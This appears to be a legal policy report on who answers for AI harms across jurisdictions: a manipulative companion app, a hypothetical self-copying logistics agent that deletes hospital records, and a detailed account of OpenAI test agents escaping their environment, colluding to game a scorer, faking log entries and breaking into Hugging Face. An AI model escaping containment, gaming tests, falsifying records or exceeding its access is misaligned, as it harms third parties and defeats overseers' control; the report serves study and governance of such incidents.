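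IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that these earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data protection, and gave little guidance on autonomous agents or human-like chatbots. In March 2026, Chinese regulators told organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Some work that affects human behaviour, emotions or health also needs review by outside experts, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

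On 10 April, five Chinese government bodies issued measures on services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. The measures took effect on 15 July. They place duties on the service's provider, such as setting up internal safeguards. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a draft from December 2025 covered services for the public in mainland China but not in-house tools or products for users abroad. The draft also prohibited emotionally manipulating users and encouraging or glorifying self-harm.

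### One harmful app under three sets of rules

Suppose a small company sells a companion app in the EU, California and China. It rents the app's model from a larger firm, which trained it with more than 10^26 operations and earned over $500 million last year. The model also has a filing in China. The app company instructs the model to keep lonely users talking for as long as possible. The app begins telling some users that nobody else cares about them, then encourages them to hurt themselves. Over three months, eight users are injured, which neither company intended.

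**The EU.** The app company is the system's provider, because it built the app and sells it under its own name. A regulator would have to show four things under the ban on manipulation:

1. The company placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These had the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they did something they would not otherwise have done.
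4. This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The chat logs would be the main evidence. Investigators could rerun similar conversations without the instruction to keep users talking, to see how much difference the instruction made. Likely harm is enough, so they would not have to wait for injuries. The Commission's examples of harm include a chatbot that promotes self-harm and a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent.

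The company's best argument is that it never set out to manipulate anyone, so the techniques were not "purposeful". But the European Commission considers the ban to cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data without anyone intending it, though not incidental manipulation by a system whose provider took appropriate precautions. A court could side with the company, especially since the Commission itself favours a narrow reading of Article 5, but the instruction about lonely users makes the company's argument weak in this case.

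The company could also argue that other events in the users' lives caused the injuries. The Commission accepts this defence for outside factors that a provider could neither foresee nor control. But a company that offers an app for lonely people should expect some users to be in distress. If the users were children, the regulator could use a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, which doesn't require proof that they lost the ability to make an informed decision. That ban doesn't treat loneliness alone as a vulnerability.

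A regulator would find it harder to bring a case against the model firm under Article 5. If the firm supplied only a model, it can argue that the ban covers systems, not models. If it supplied a working chatbot with its own filters and default instructions, a regulator could treat that as a system, but would have to show that the chatbot was reasonably likely to manipulate people in this way. The firm also has separate duties as a model provider, and may have to report the injuries as a serious incident if the model poses systemic risk.

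If the app company has an annual turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €1.4 million, because the lower limit applies to small companies. The higher limit would apply to the model firm.

California's SB 53 doesn't cover the app company, because it didn't train a frontier model. The model firm is a large frontier developer, but this event probably isn't a critical safety incident. Nobody stole the weights or deceived the firm, and eight injuries in separate conversations fall far short of 50 in a single incident. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but it isn't the murder or assault named in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

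An accuser could argue that the model was out of control and caused bodily injury. This argument has some chance because SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but a model that follows an app's instructions too closely is an unusual example of it. Even if the argument succeeded, the attorney general would still have to show that the firm had discovered the incident and failed to report it in time.

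California still provides a remedy through another law, SB 243. It requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and lets injured users sue. The law applies to the app's operator, whatever the size of the model.

In China, the app company is the most obvious party to charge. The generative AI rules forbid services from endangering other people's physical or mental health, and the 2026 measures put further duties on companies that offer artificial companions. The regulator would have to show that the app was a service for the public and that it produced the harmful messages or lacked required safeguards, but would not obviously need to prove that the messages caused each injury. Registering the app and building it on a filed model would not be a defence.

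A Chinese regulator could also question the model firm, because it provides a service through its interface. Under the generative AI rules, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, report it and correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model. The app company can delete its instruction about lonely users, but only the model firm can retrain a rented model. A lasting correction might therefore require both companies to act.

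| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules mainly regulate here | The app, as an AI system on the market | Frontier models and their developers | The service that the public uses |
| Charge against the app company | Yes, for prohibited manipulation | None | Yes, as the service's provider |
| Charge against the model firm | Possible if it supplied a system, or broke its duties as a model provider | Unlikely, unless it failed to report a qualifying incident | Possible, as the provider of the model's interface |
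| What an accuser must show | A manipulative technique, impaired decisions, actual or likely serious harm, and a plausible link | That the event met the definition and the firm didn't report it in time | Harmful output or missing safeguards |
| Proof that a company intended harm | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed for an order to correct the service |
| Who acts | A national authority on the app, the Commission on the model | The state attorney general | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
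| Likely remedy | A fine, or withdrawal of the app | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Correction or suspension of the service, with penalties under other laws |

The results would change in the EU and China if one company had made both the model and the app. In the EU, the AI Office could normally investigate both, and the company could not blame an unrelated supplier. In China, the company would be responsible for the service and could retrain the model itself. SB 53 would probably still not apply, because having one company make both would not bring the event closer to the law's definition of an incident.

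If the app company had instead downloaded published weights and fine-tuned them, it would still be the app's provider in the EU, and it would probably need its own generative AI filing in China. It would still have no obligations under SB 53 unless it had used more than 10^26 operations itself. The original developer could no longer shut off the app or monitor its conversations, so regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the app company.

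## Which state answers when training, hosting and use cross borders

A regulator can only fine companies within its reach. If the developer, the data centre and the deployer are all abroad, the country where the harm occurs may have nobody at home to charge. Private claimants face the same problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open models. If the chatbot gives people false health information, the company's liability is fairly clear, but the law hasn't settled whether Meta would share it. The injured country may therefore have to work out which other government to turn to.

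### Two arguments against a state

Under the UN International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible if conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. An accuser can argue that somebody else's conduct counts as the state's (attribution), or that the state failed in its own duty to prevent the harm.

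Conduct counts as a state's own in four main situations:

- An organ of the state did it, such as a ministry, an army or a town council. This includes official acts that exceeded the organ's instructions.
- A person or company did it while exercising governmental powers that the law had given them, as a private prison firm does.
- Someone did it on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
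- The state later acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own.

Being headquartered in a country is not one of the listed grounds for attributing a developer's conduct to that country's government.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. That matters less when a government runs the agent, because others can accuse the ministry that chose to use it. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, treats attacks an army carries out with AI as acts of the state, because the army is a state organ.

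In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had armed, trained and paid, did not count as acts of the United States. Even a decisive American part in financing, supplying and planning was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. By the same reasoning, a government could pay for an AI company's chips, supply its data and help choose its customers without becoming responsible, under this test, for what the company's agents do.

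The Court applied the test again in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's accusation that Serbia was responsible for genocide at Srebrenica. It found that Serbia had not directed or controlled the killings. It rejected the looser "overall control" test from the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Tadić* case because that test would make states responsible for too much. Zigane prefers the looser test for AI weapons, arguing that people control them less closely and that a direct order is extremely hard to prove. This is a fair argument for changing the law, but an accuser before the International Court would still have to meet the stricter test unless a treaty replaced it.

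A state can breach a duty to prevent harm even when it does not control the people who cause it. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, they were acting as private individuals, but Iran still breached its own duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state later, when Iran's leaders endorsed it and kept it going.

The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. A state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

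Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, including the close watch Albania kept on the strait, because a victim can rarely collect direct evidence inside another country. British ships had also swept the channel for mines to gather evidence without Albania's consent, and the Court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A government that broke into a foreign data centre to copy an agent's logs could expect a similar ruling.

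In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, although it did not attribute the genocide itself to Serbia. Serbia had unusual influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, should have known of the serious risk, and did nothing. Its duty was to use all means reasonably available, so it could not argue in its defense that its efforts might have failed. Serbia did not have to pay compensation, however, because Bosnia couldn't show that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had acted. The Court also cautioned that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, not setting a general standard for every treaty with a duty to prevent.

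The International Court of Justice gave the most recent guidance in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court said that a state's diligence should be judged objectively and can include assessing a risky activity beforehand and notifying other states. According to a passage of the opinion quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a state may be responsible for not taking the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private actors' emissions.

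It is uncertain whether a similar duty already covers AI. The Partnership on AI's staff say that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy agents on their territory. UN members have agreed to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but the British and Israeli governments have doubted that a binding rule exists, so a red-line treaty would do better to state the duty explicitly.

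### One agent and five states

A company headquartered in state A trains a model in B and runs it on servers in C. It sells a delivery firm in D a logistics agent that uses the model. On Monday, while trying to speed up a late shipment of medical supplies, the agent breaks into a hospital's network in E and copies its own software there. The copy keeps sending requests to the model in C. On Tuesday, E warns the other four governments, but none of them acts. On Friday, the copy deletes patient records to free up disk space. The break-in costs the hospital €3 million and the deletion another €9 million.

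Suppose all five states have joined a treaty that forbids AI systems from copying themselves without permission and requires each party to take reasonable steps to prevent this within its jurisdiction. E has to rely on the duty to prevent, because every company involved is private and no government gave the agent orders.

| State | What E must show | Where the evidence is | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
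| A (headquarters) | A knew or should have known that the model could copy itself, or ignored the warning, and could have made the company act | The company's test results and its reports to A's regulators | Everything happened abroad, on foreign servers |
| B (training) | B should have required tests, and the tests would have revealed the ability | Training records and data-centre permits | Training had finished, and the weights had left, before anyone saw a problem |
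| C (hosting) | C learned that servers on its territory were supporting the agent and let them continue | E's warning and the host's logs | It could not see what customers were running, and had too little time to check |
| D (deployment) | D let firms run such agents without reasonable controls, or ignored the warning | The delivery firm's logs and settings | The firm followed the developer's instructions |

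E's warning makes it much easier to prove what a government knew. For Monday's break-in, which came before the warning, E has to prove what each government should have known, which is difficult unless the company had reported a similar event. A has the most to explain if its law requires such reports. For Friday's deletion, E can produce its message as evidence. C then resembles Albania in one respect, because it knew of a danger on its territory. The comparison is poor for the period before Tuesday, since Albania was watching the strait and few governments watch what runs in a commercial data centre.

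After the warning, any of three governments could have prevented the deletion. A could have ordered the company to cut off the agent's account. Such an order can work within hours, as when Anthropic switched off two models after the US Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. C could have made the host disconnect the servers, and D could have made the delivery firm cancel its subscription. B had nothing to switch off, and E would probably lose a case against it unless E could show that a test during training would have revealed the ability and that B would then have stopped the model from leaving.

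A, C and D can't avoid responsibility by blaming one another. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that, on the Court's view of climate harm, other causes do not exempt a state from making reparation. The Court still required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", as SDG News' *UN's Top Court Warns States Face Legal Consequences for Climate Harm* reported. Bosnia's claim for compensation failed on this requirement, but E should meet it for the €9 million, because disconnecting the model on Tuesday would have stopped the copy from doing anything on Friday.

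The 2001 articles let an injured state invoke the responsibility of each state that took part in the same wrongful act, though it can't recover more than its loss. If C paid the whole €9 million, E could not collect it again from A or D, but C could ask them to contribute. The articles are less clear about a case like this one, where three states each broke a separate duty and together allowed a single injury. The textbook chapter *State Responsibility* refers readers to guiding principles on shared responsibility by André Nollkaemper and other scholars.

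Climate law offers little help in working out each state's share. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court thought it scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to global emissions. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas training, hosting and deployment do different things. The hospital's loss required all three. Even for emissions, measuring a state's contribution doesn't settle its share of responsibility. Judge Georg Nolte stressed in a separate declaration that science cannot determine the extent of a state's wrongfulness, according to Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*.

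E's case would be much simpler if the delivery firm were D's postal ministry. The ministry's use of the agent would then be D's own conduct, so E would not have to prove that D had failed to supervise anyone. D might reply that nobody in the ministry wanted the agent to break in. That would be a good defence if the treaty forbade only deliberate copying, but not if it forbade copying regardless of intent.

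A different rule applies if D's government used the agent on purpose with help from A's government. Zigane lists three conditions for holding a state responsible for assisting another: it knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful, it meant to facilitate the act and did so, and the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. Approving an export licence for an ordinary logistics product would not meet these conditions.

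Finally, E needs somewhere to bring its claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Partnership on AI's staff point out that there is no central enforcement body and that geopolitical divisions often prevent the Security Council from acting. E could take countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations towards C, but these are much more useful to a powerful state than to a small one.

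### The same harm from published weights

Now suppose the company in A had published the weights. The delivery firm in D downloads them and runs the agent on its own computers. On Monday the agent copies the weights and its software to the hospital's machines, where they run.

This time, E's warning on Tuesday achieves nothing. A can't make the company cut off an account, because there isn't one, and no host in C is running the model. D can stop the original agent but not the copy. Only E's own government can prevent Friday's deletion, so none of the others can owe the €9 million for failing to respond.

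E's best argument against A would instead be that A should not have allowed the company to publish the weights without adequate tests. E would have to show what A could have known when the weights were published, possibly years earlier, and persuade a court that a careful government would have stepped in. If most governments were allowing similar releases then, A could argue that it had met the ordinary standard. That argument would be weaker if several incidents were already known, because the standard of diligence changes as knowledge improves.

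If a download site in another country ignored a request to remove the file, E could hardly prove that this made a difference when hundreds of other copies existed. If the person who ran the agent was anonymous, E might never find out which country was D. Chesterman (2021) warns in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that it may be impossible to link some harmful AI systems to any jurisdiction.

Rules on published weights work best before release, so the useful duties fall mostly on the states where the company trains and manages the model.

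### Space law

Space law avoids many of these problems. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and it must authorise and continually supervise the company's activities. If AI law had the same rule, E would not need to prove that A controlled a private developer, but it would still have to show that the developer's work was a national activity of A.

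The Liability Convention of 1972 determines who pays. It recognises four kinds of "launching State":

- the state that launches the object
- the state that procures the launch
- the state whose territory is used
- the state whose facility is used

Several states can be launching States at once. When the American company Rocket Lab launches from New Zealand, both countries can be launching States. They are jointly liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from either. For damage on the ground, the victim doesn't have to prove fault. A launching State keeps that status permanently, even if a foreign company later buys the satellite.

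In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across hundreds of kilometres. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed just over C$6 million. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

This was about as simple as such a case can be. One government had built, launched and operated the satellite, nobody disputed whose it was, and Canada did not have to prove carelessness. Canada still needed more than three years to recover half of its claim, or about a fifth of what it had spent. Clear liability rules help a victim negotiate, but they don't guarantee payment. If diplomacy fails, the convention provides for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

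Applying the four categories to AI requires deciding what counts as the launch. If it is training, A and B would be liable for the hospital's €12 million, because A procured the training and B supplied the territory, while C and D would not. If it is putting the model into operation, A and C would be liable instead. Only A would be liable in both cases, because its company arranged both.

Satellite launches are also rare and easy to see, and satellites aren't copied afterwards as published weights can be. If A remained liable forever for every copy of the weights, including copies that strangers had retrained, it would have a strong reason to forbid publication. Some people would welcome that, but drafters should choose it openly rather than bring it about by borrowing a definition written for satellites.

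### Ships and their flags

Under the law of the sea, a ship has the nationality of the one country whose flag it is entitled to fly, and on the high seas it is normally subject only to that country's jurisdiction. That country, called the flag state, must supervise the ship's safety, crew and equipment. In a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated this as a duty of diligence, so a flag state is liable only if it fails to take the necessary measures to prevent violations by its ships.

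Under a similar register for AI, each model or system would have one flag, and E would complain to that government instead of comparing four defendants.

The drawback is that shipowners choose their flags. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping capacity, although owners elsewhere control most of those ships. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but in the *M/V Saiga* case of 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that this does not let other states challenge a registration. An AI developer could choose where to register its models even more easily, since it would have no crew or engine to move.

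Port states partly make up for weak enforcement by the states where ships are registered. A government can inspect a foreign ship that enters its ports and detain it if it is unsafe, whatever its flag. The equivalent for AI would be inspection by the countries where companies sell their systems. That works for a company that wants customers in those countries, but it doesn't cover the case of the hospital in E, which never bought anything.

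### Choosing a link for AI

Any definition that relies on a single link gives companies a reason to move that link.

| Link to the state | Who answers | What a company could move | How easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | A | The parent company's registration | Easily on paper, but less so if the rule considers where managers and engineers work |
| Training | B | The next training run | With some difficulty, because it needs a very large data centre |
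| Hosting | C | The servers it rents | Very easily, because copying the weights takes hours |
| Deployment | D | The contract, through a foreign subsidiary or reseller | Fairly easily |
| Market or place of harm | E | Nothing, unless it leaves the market | Hardly at all |

The last link is the most stable, which makes it useful for regulating companies. But it cannot show which government should compensate E, because it points to E itself.

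Of the others, the place where people manage the model is probably the best main link, because those people can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, and moving them is harder than renting servers abroad. But a treaty should also give the other states duties that match what they can do. B could require tests before the weights leave, and the treaty could require C and D to respond to a warning within a fixed time. To avoid all these duties, a company would have to move its staff, training and servers to countries with weak rules, and find its customers in such countries too.

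Joint liability without proof of fault, as for satellites, would protect E best. But it would be harsh on B and C, which might earn little from a data centre and face an enormous claim. They would probably demand insurance or a promise of repayment from A before allowing a data centre. Joint liability might be worth that trouble for harms that could kill thousands of people, but the duty to prevent harm seems enough for a hospital's deleted records.

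Governments have recently based their jurisdiction over AI on different connections to their territory, mostly according to what each can enforce. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell systems in the EU, and to some foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output. China's rules on generative AI apply to services that reach the public in mainland China.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, as The Business Times explained in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the example's terms,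 companies based in A had been avoiding a control on A's imports by training in B. The new rule makes B's location much less important because the licence requirement depends on who uses the chips.

The move appears to matter to the companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. But companies can also avoid a customer test, for example by renting through a firm that hides its Chinese owner, or by spreading the work across so many data centres that none supplies a "significant" amount.

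The United States might not be any of the five states in such a case. It can still regulate the data centre through its power to license the chips, even if the company, the servers and the victim are all elsewhere. But that power doesn't make it responsible for what others train on the chips. Governments generally want more of this power and less liability, which is one reason a treaty that ties liability to the power will be hard to negotiate.

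### What international lawyers propose

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology leaders' own warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the Oxford Process, which Koh and other experts formed during the COVID-19 pandemic, has produced several statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories, and plans to address AI. A similar statement on AI could set out what a careful host state should do after a warning. It would not bind anyone, but a court could use it as evidence of what diligence requires.

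Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that they can verify, report and have independently audited. Such constraints would help E, whose main difficulty is that nearly all the evidence is in other countries. If auditors had recorded the model copying itself in a test and sent the result to A, E could prove what A knew before Monday.

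Chesterman would go further and create an international AI agency to enforce global red lines, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though states would still do most of the enforcing. Under the nuclear agency's bargain, countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology and accept checks that they aren't using it for weapons. A similar bargain would be less attractive for AI, since a country can already download capable models without promising anything in return.

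Tran finds several possible models for compensation in nuclear, environmental and vaccine law. One is to channel all liability to a single party, as nuclear treaties do with a plant's operator, so that victims don't have to work out who in the supply chain is responsible. Another is a shared fund, which could pay the hospital before anyone had decided between A, C and D. Tran deliberately doesn't recommend a specific design, because rivalry between governments makes agreement on binding liability unlikely. A fund seems the most practical of these models for published weights, where there may be no state that E can successfully charge.

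*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy agents built to obey particular treaties. If this worked, it could prevent some breaches by a postal ministry's agent. It would not cover a private firm's agent unless states also imposed the requirement on companies.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, would ban artificial superintelligence and require each party to prevent its development within the party's "borders and jurisdictions". That phrase clearly covers B, where the training happens. It is less clear whether A must also stop its own company from training in B, and a company looking for a gap would probably try this one first. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence development in countries that had not joined, the obvious places for a company to relocate.

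## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, charged to each unit in turn

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. Both companies have published accounts, and outside researchers have analysed most of the agents' logs, so an accuser would have unusually good evidence.

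### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software through a specified flaw. Two OpenAI models took part in the intrusion, the publicly sold GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. It intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet.

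Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the logs. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most hoped to learn how ExploitGym was scored so that they could fake a pass. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed without breaking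 into anything.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, and the company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

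| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet and use exposed Hugging Face credentials | An OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on an internal OpenAI service | After an alert, OpenAI's on-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
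| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | Responders find the break-in, but the leaders in charge don't realise how much the agents are communicating |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | Hugging Face doesn't know which model the attacker used |
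| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

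OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the shared service from that research environment. By 23 July it had shut down the prototype's whole model family and locked away the weights, apart from one version that it missed until 29 July. It also stopped training the prototype and any models derived from it, but kept Sol on sale.

### The weights

Suppose a red line in force that July had forbidden "unauthorised intrusion by AI" without specifying who or what would be in breach. OpenAI admits the intrusion, so an accuser would only have to choose a defendant.

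The attacking agents ran two sets of weights, about 95% the prototype and about 5% Sol, according to Wijk and colleagues. Prototype agents found the way in and did most of the damage. But a Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker, using a method that another agent had worked out, and other Sol agents read data from private or protected datasets. This shows that Sol could join an intrusion, but not that it would start one.

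The 95% figure also doesn't show that the prototype was more likely to attack than Sol, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each model it launched. Suppose it launched 20,000 agents, and 665 prototype agents and 35 Sol agents attacked. If the 20,000 were split evenly between the models, 6.65% of the prototype agents and 0.35% of the Sol agents would have attacked, a 19-fold difference. If 19,000 ran the prototype and 1,000 ran Sol, the rate would have been 3.5% for both.

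**Whether reduced refusals make a different model.** OpenAI could argue that the Sol in the test was a different model from the one it sells. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, switching off a separate classifier changes the system but not the model. Wijk and colleagues report that the test did not use a "helpful-only" Sol, meaning one trained to comply with almost any request. But OpenAI says Sol ran "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards", which leaves some room for other changes.

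If OpenAI had retrained Sol to refuse less, the weights would differ from the ones customers use. A type rule like SALT II's would still count both versions as capable of intrusion. OpenAI applied something close to a type rule to the prototype when it shut down the whole family and every derivative.

OpenAI was less willing to group models together in another case. On 19 July, agents running a third model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. The third model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. OpenAI stressed that the third model was "a distinct model with different post-training", which is the argument a developer would make to keep one model's breach from counting against others in its family.

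To tie the intrusion to either set of weights, an accuser would need results for each model alone in other scaffolds and for other companies' models in the same test. Nobody has published these results. The prototype, the model under most suspicion, would now be hard to test because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. That was a sensible way to contain it, but a regulator would have to order OpenAI to restore it somewhere secure before anyone could examine it.

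Hugging Face could not, on its own, have identified the weights. It had a detailed log of the attack but still didn't know whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model.

The best argument against attributing the intrusion to the weights is that the same model behaves very differently in OpenAI's products, which favours attributing it to the system instead.

### The test setup

The system here was the models together with the tasks, the test environment, the shared service and the reduced safeguards. One clear advantage of charging all of it is that the accuser doesn't have to decide which agent's act was the intrusion. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but they joined into a single operation in which one found credentials, another found the way in and hundreds more helped them spread.

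There is good evidence that the setup mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks computers outside its assigned task. The attack rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions from OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, the second model that those products use to review risky commands would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

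However, OpenAI gave only the ratio and didn't say which model it tested. A fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both 100-fold, but the first would leave a product 50 times more likely to attack. The comparison also changed only the model's surroundings, so without the same figures for other weights, nobody can work out how much of the behaviour needed both this setup and these models.

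The outside assessment doesn't establish how often the attack would happen again, because Wijk and colleagues did not repeat the test and had no access to the prototype. Their closest figure is that more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board joined the attack. But those agents were reading one another's messages, so they were far from 533 independent trials. If the correlation between them was 0.5, the formula for effective trials gives about two. The incident proves that the behaviour can occur under these conditions, but its rate is unknown.

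OpenAI's best defence of the setup is that it was a laboratory test with a legitimate purpose. A company has to reduce some safeguards to find out what a model can do, and OpenAI never put this system into service. The defence would succeed under a red line that covers only released products, but it is much weaker under a general rule against intrusion, because switching off the safeguards inside the test made the barriers around it more important. Withdrawing the setup would achieve little now, since OpenAI has already taken it apart.

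### The agents

Investigators can usually identify which agent did what. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them. They know which agent started the main message board and which one found working Hugging Face credentials. A third agent was the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers and then helped direct the others.

Many agents recognised in their logged reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted that it was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another called the activity malicious and stayed out. A search of about 1,300 logs found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

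A defence lawyer could still attack this evidence, because at least 96 of the logs (about 7%) contain commands or results that the agents faked, and most of the logs are missing some of the agent's activity. The fakes the researchers found were small experiments meant to fool the scorer, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

The researchers had so much text to read that they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. They also found that the analysis was often written from the point of view of the agent being studied.

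An agent's best defence would be that other agents had asked it to help and that OpenAI had trained it to cooperate. Punishing it would be pointless in any case, because many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI knew what they had done.

The threat of a shutdown would probably not have deterred the agents either. Several ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result. Another was running low on computing budget and sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task. That newer agent then directed much of the group's work.

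### OpenAI

OpenAI trained both models, set up the test, launched the agents and ran the servers they escaped from, so it can't blame a separate developer or deployer. It could blame the firm whose software had the flaws, the people who had left credentials exposed online, or the researchers who had put impossible tasks in ExploitGym. All of them contributed to the intrusion, but none could watch the agents or switch them off.

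If the red line barred a company from letting any AI it controls break into outside computers, the admitted facts would be enough to show a violation. OpenAI's own timeline would be the best evidence if the accuser also had to prove carelessness. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, on-call staff linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, yet the company resumed testing two days later.

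OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

The prototype's training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI reviewed the logs of one training run behind the prototype and found that agents had probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI found this pattern only after the incident, so an accuser would have to show that a careful developer would have looked sooner.

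The company has a serious defence. It had isolated the agents from the open internet. After the July break-in, it removed the shared password, blocked the flaws it knew about and reported one to the software's maker. The agents then escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The company told Hugging Face on the day it linked the intrusion to the agents, and told the public the next day.

This defence is reasonable for the period before 27 June. It is weak after 5 July, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents would attack the systems around them. It had repaired the flaw they used but had done nothing about their tendency to look for another.

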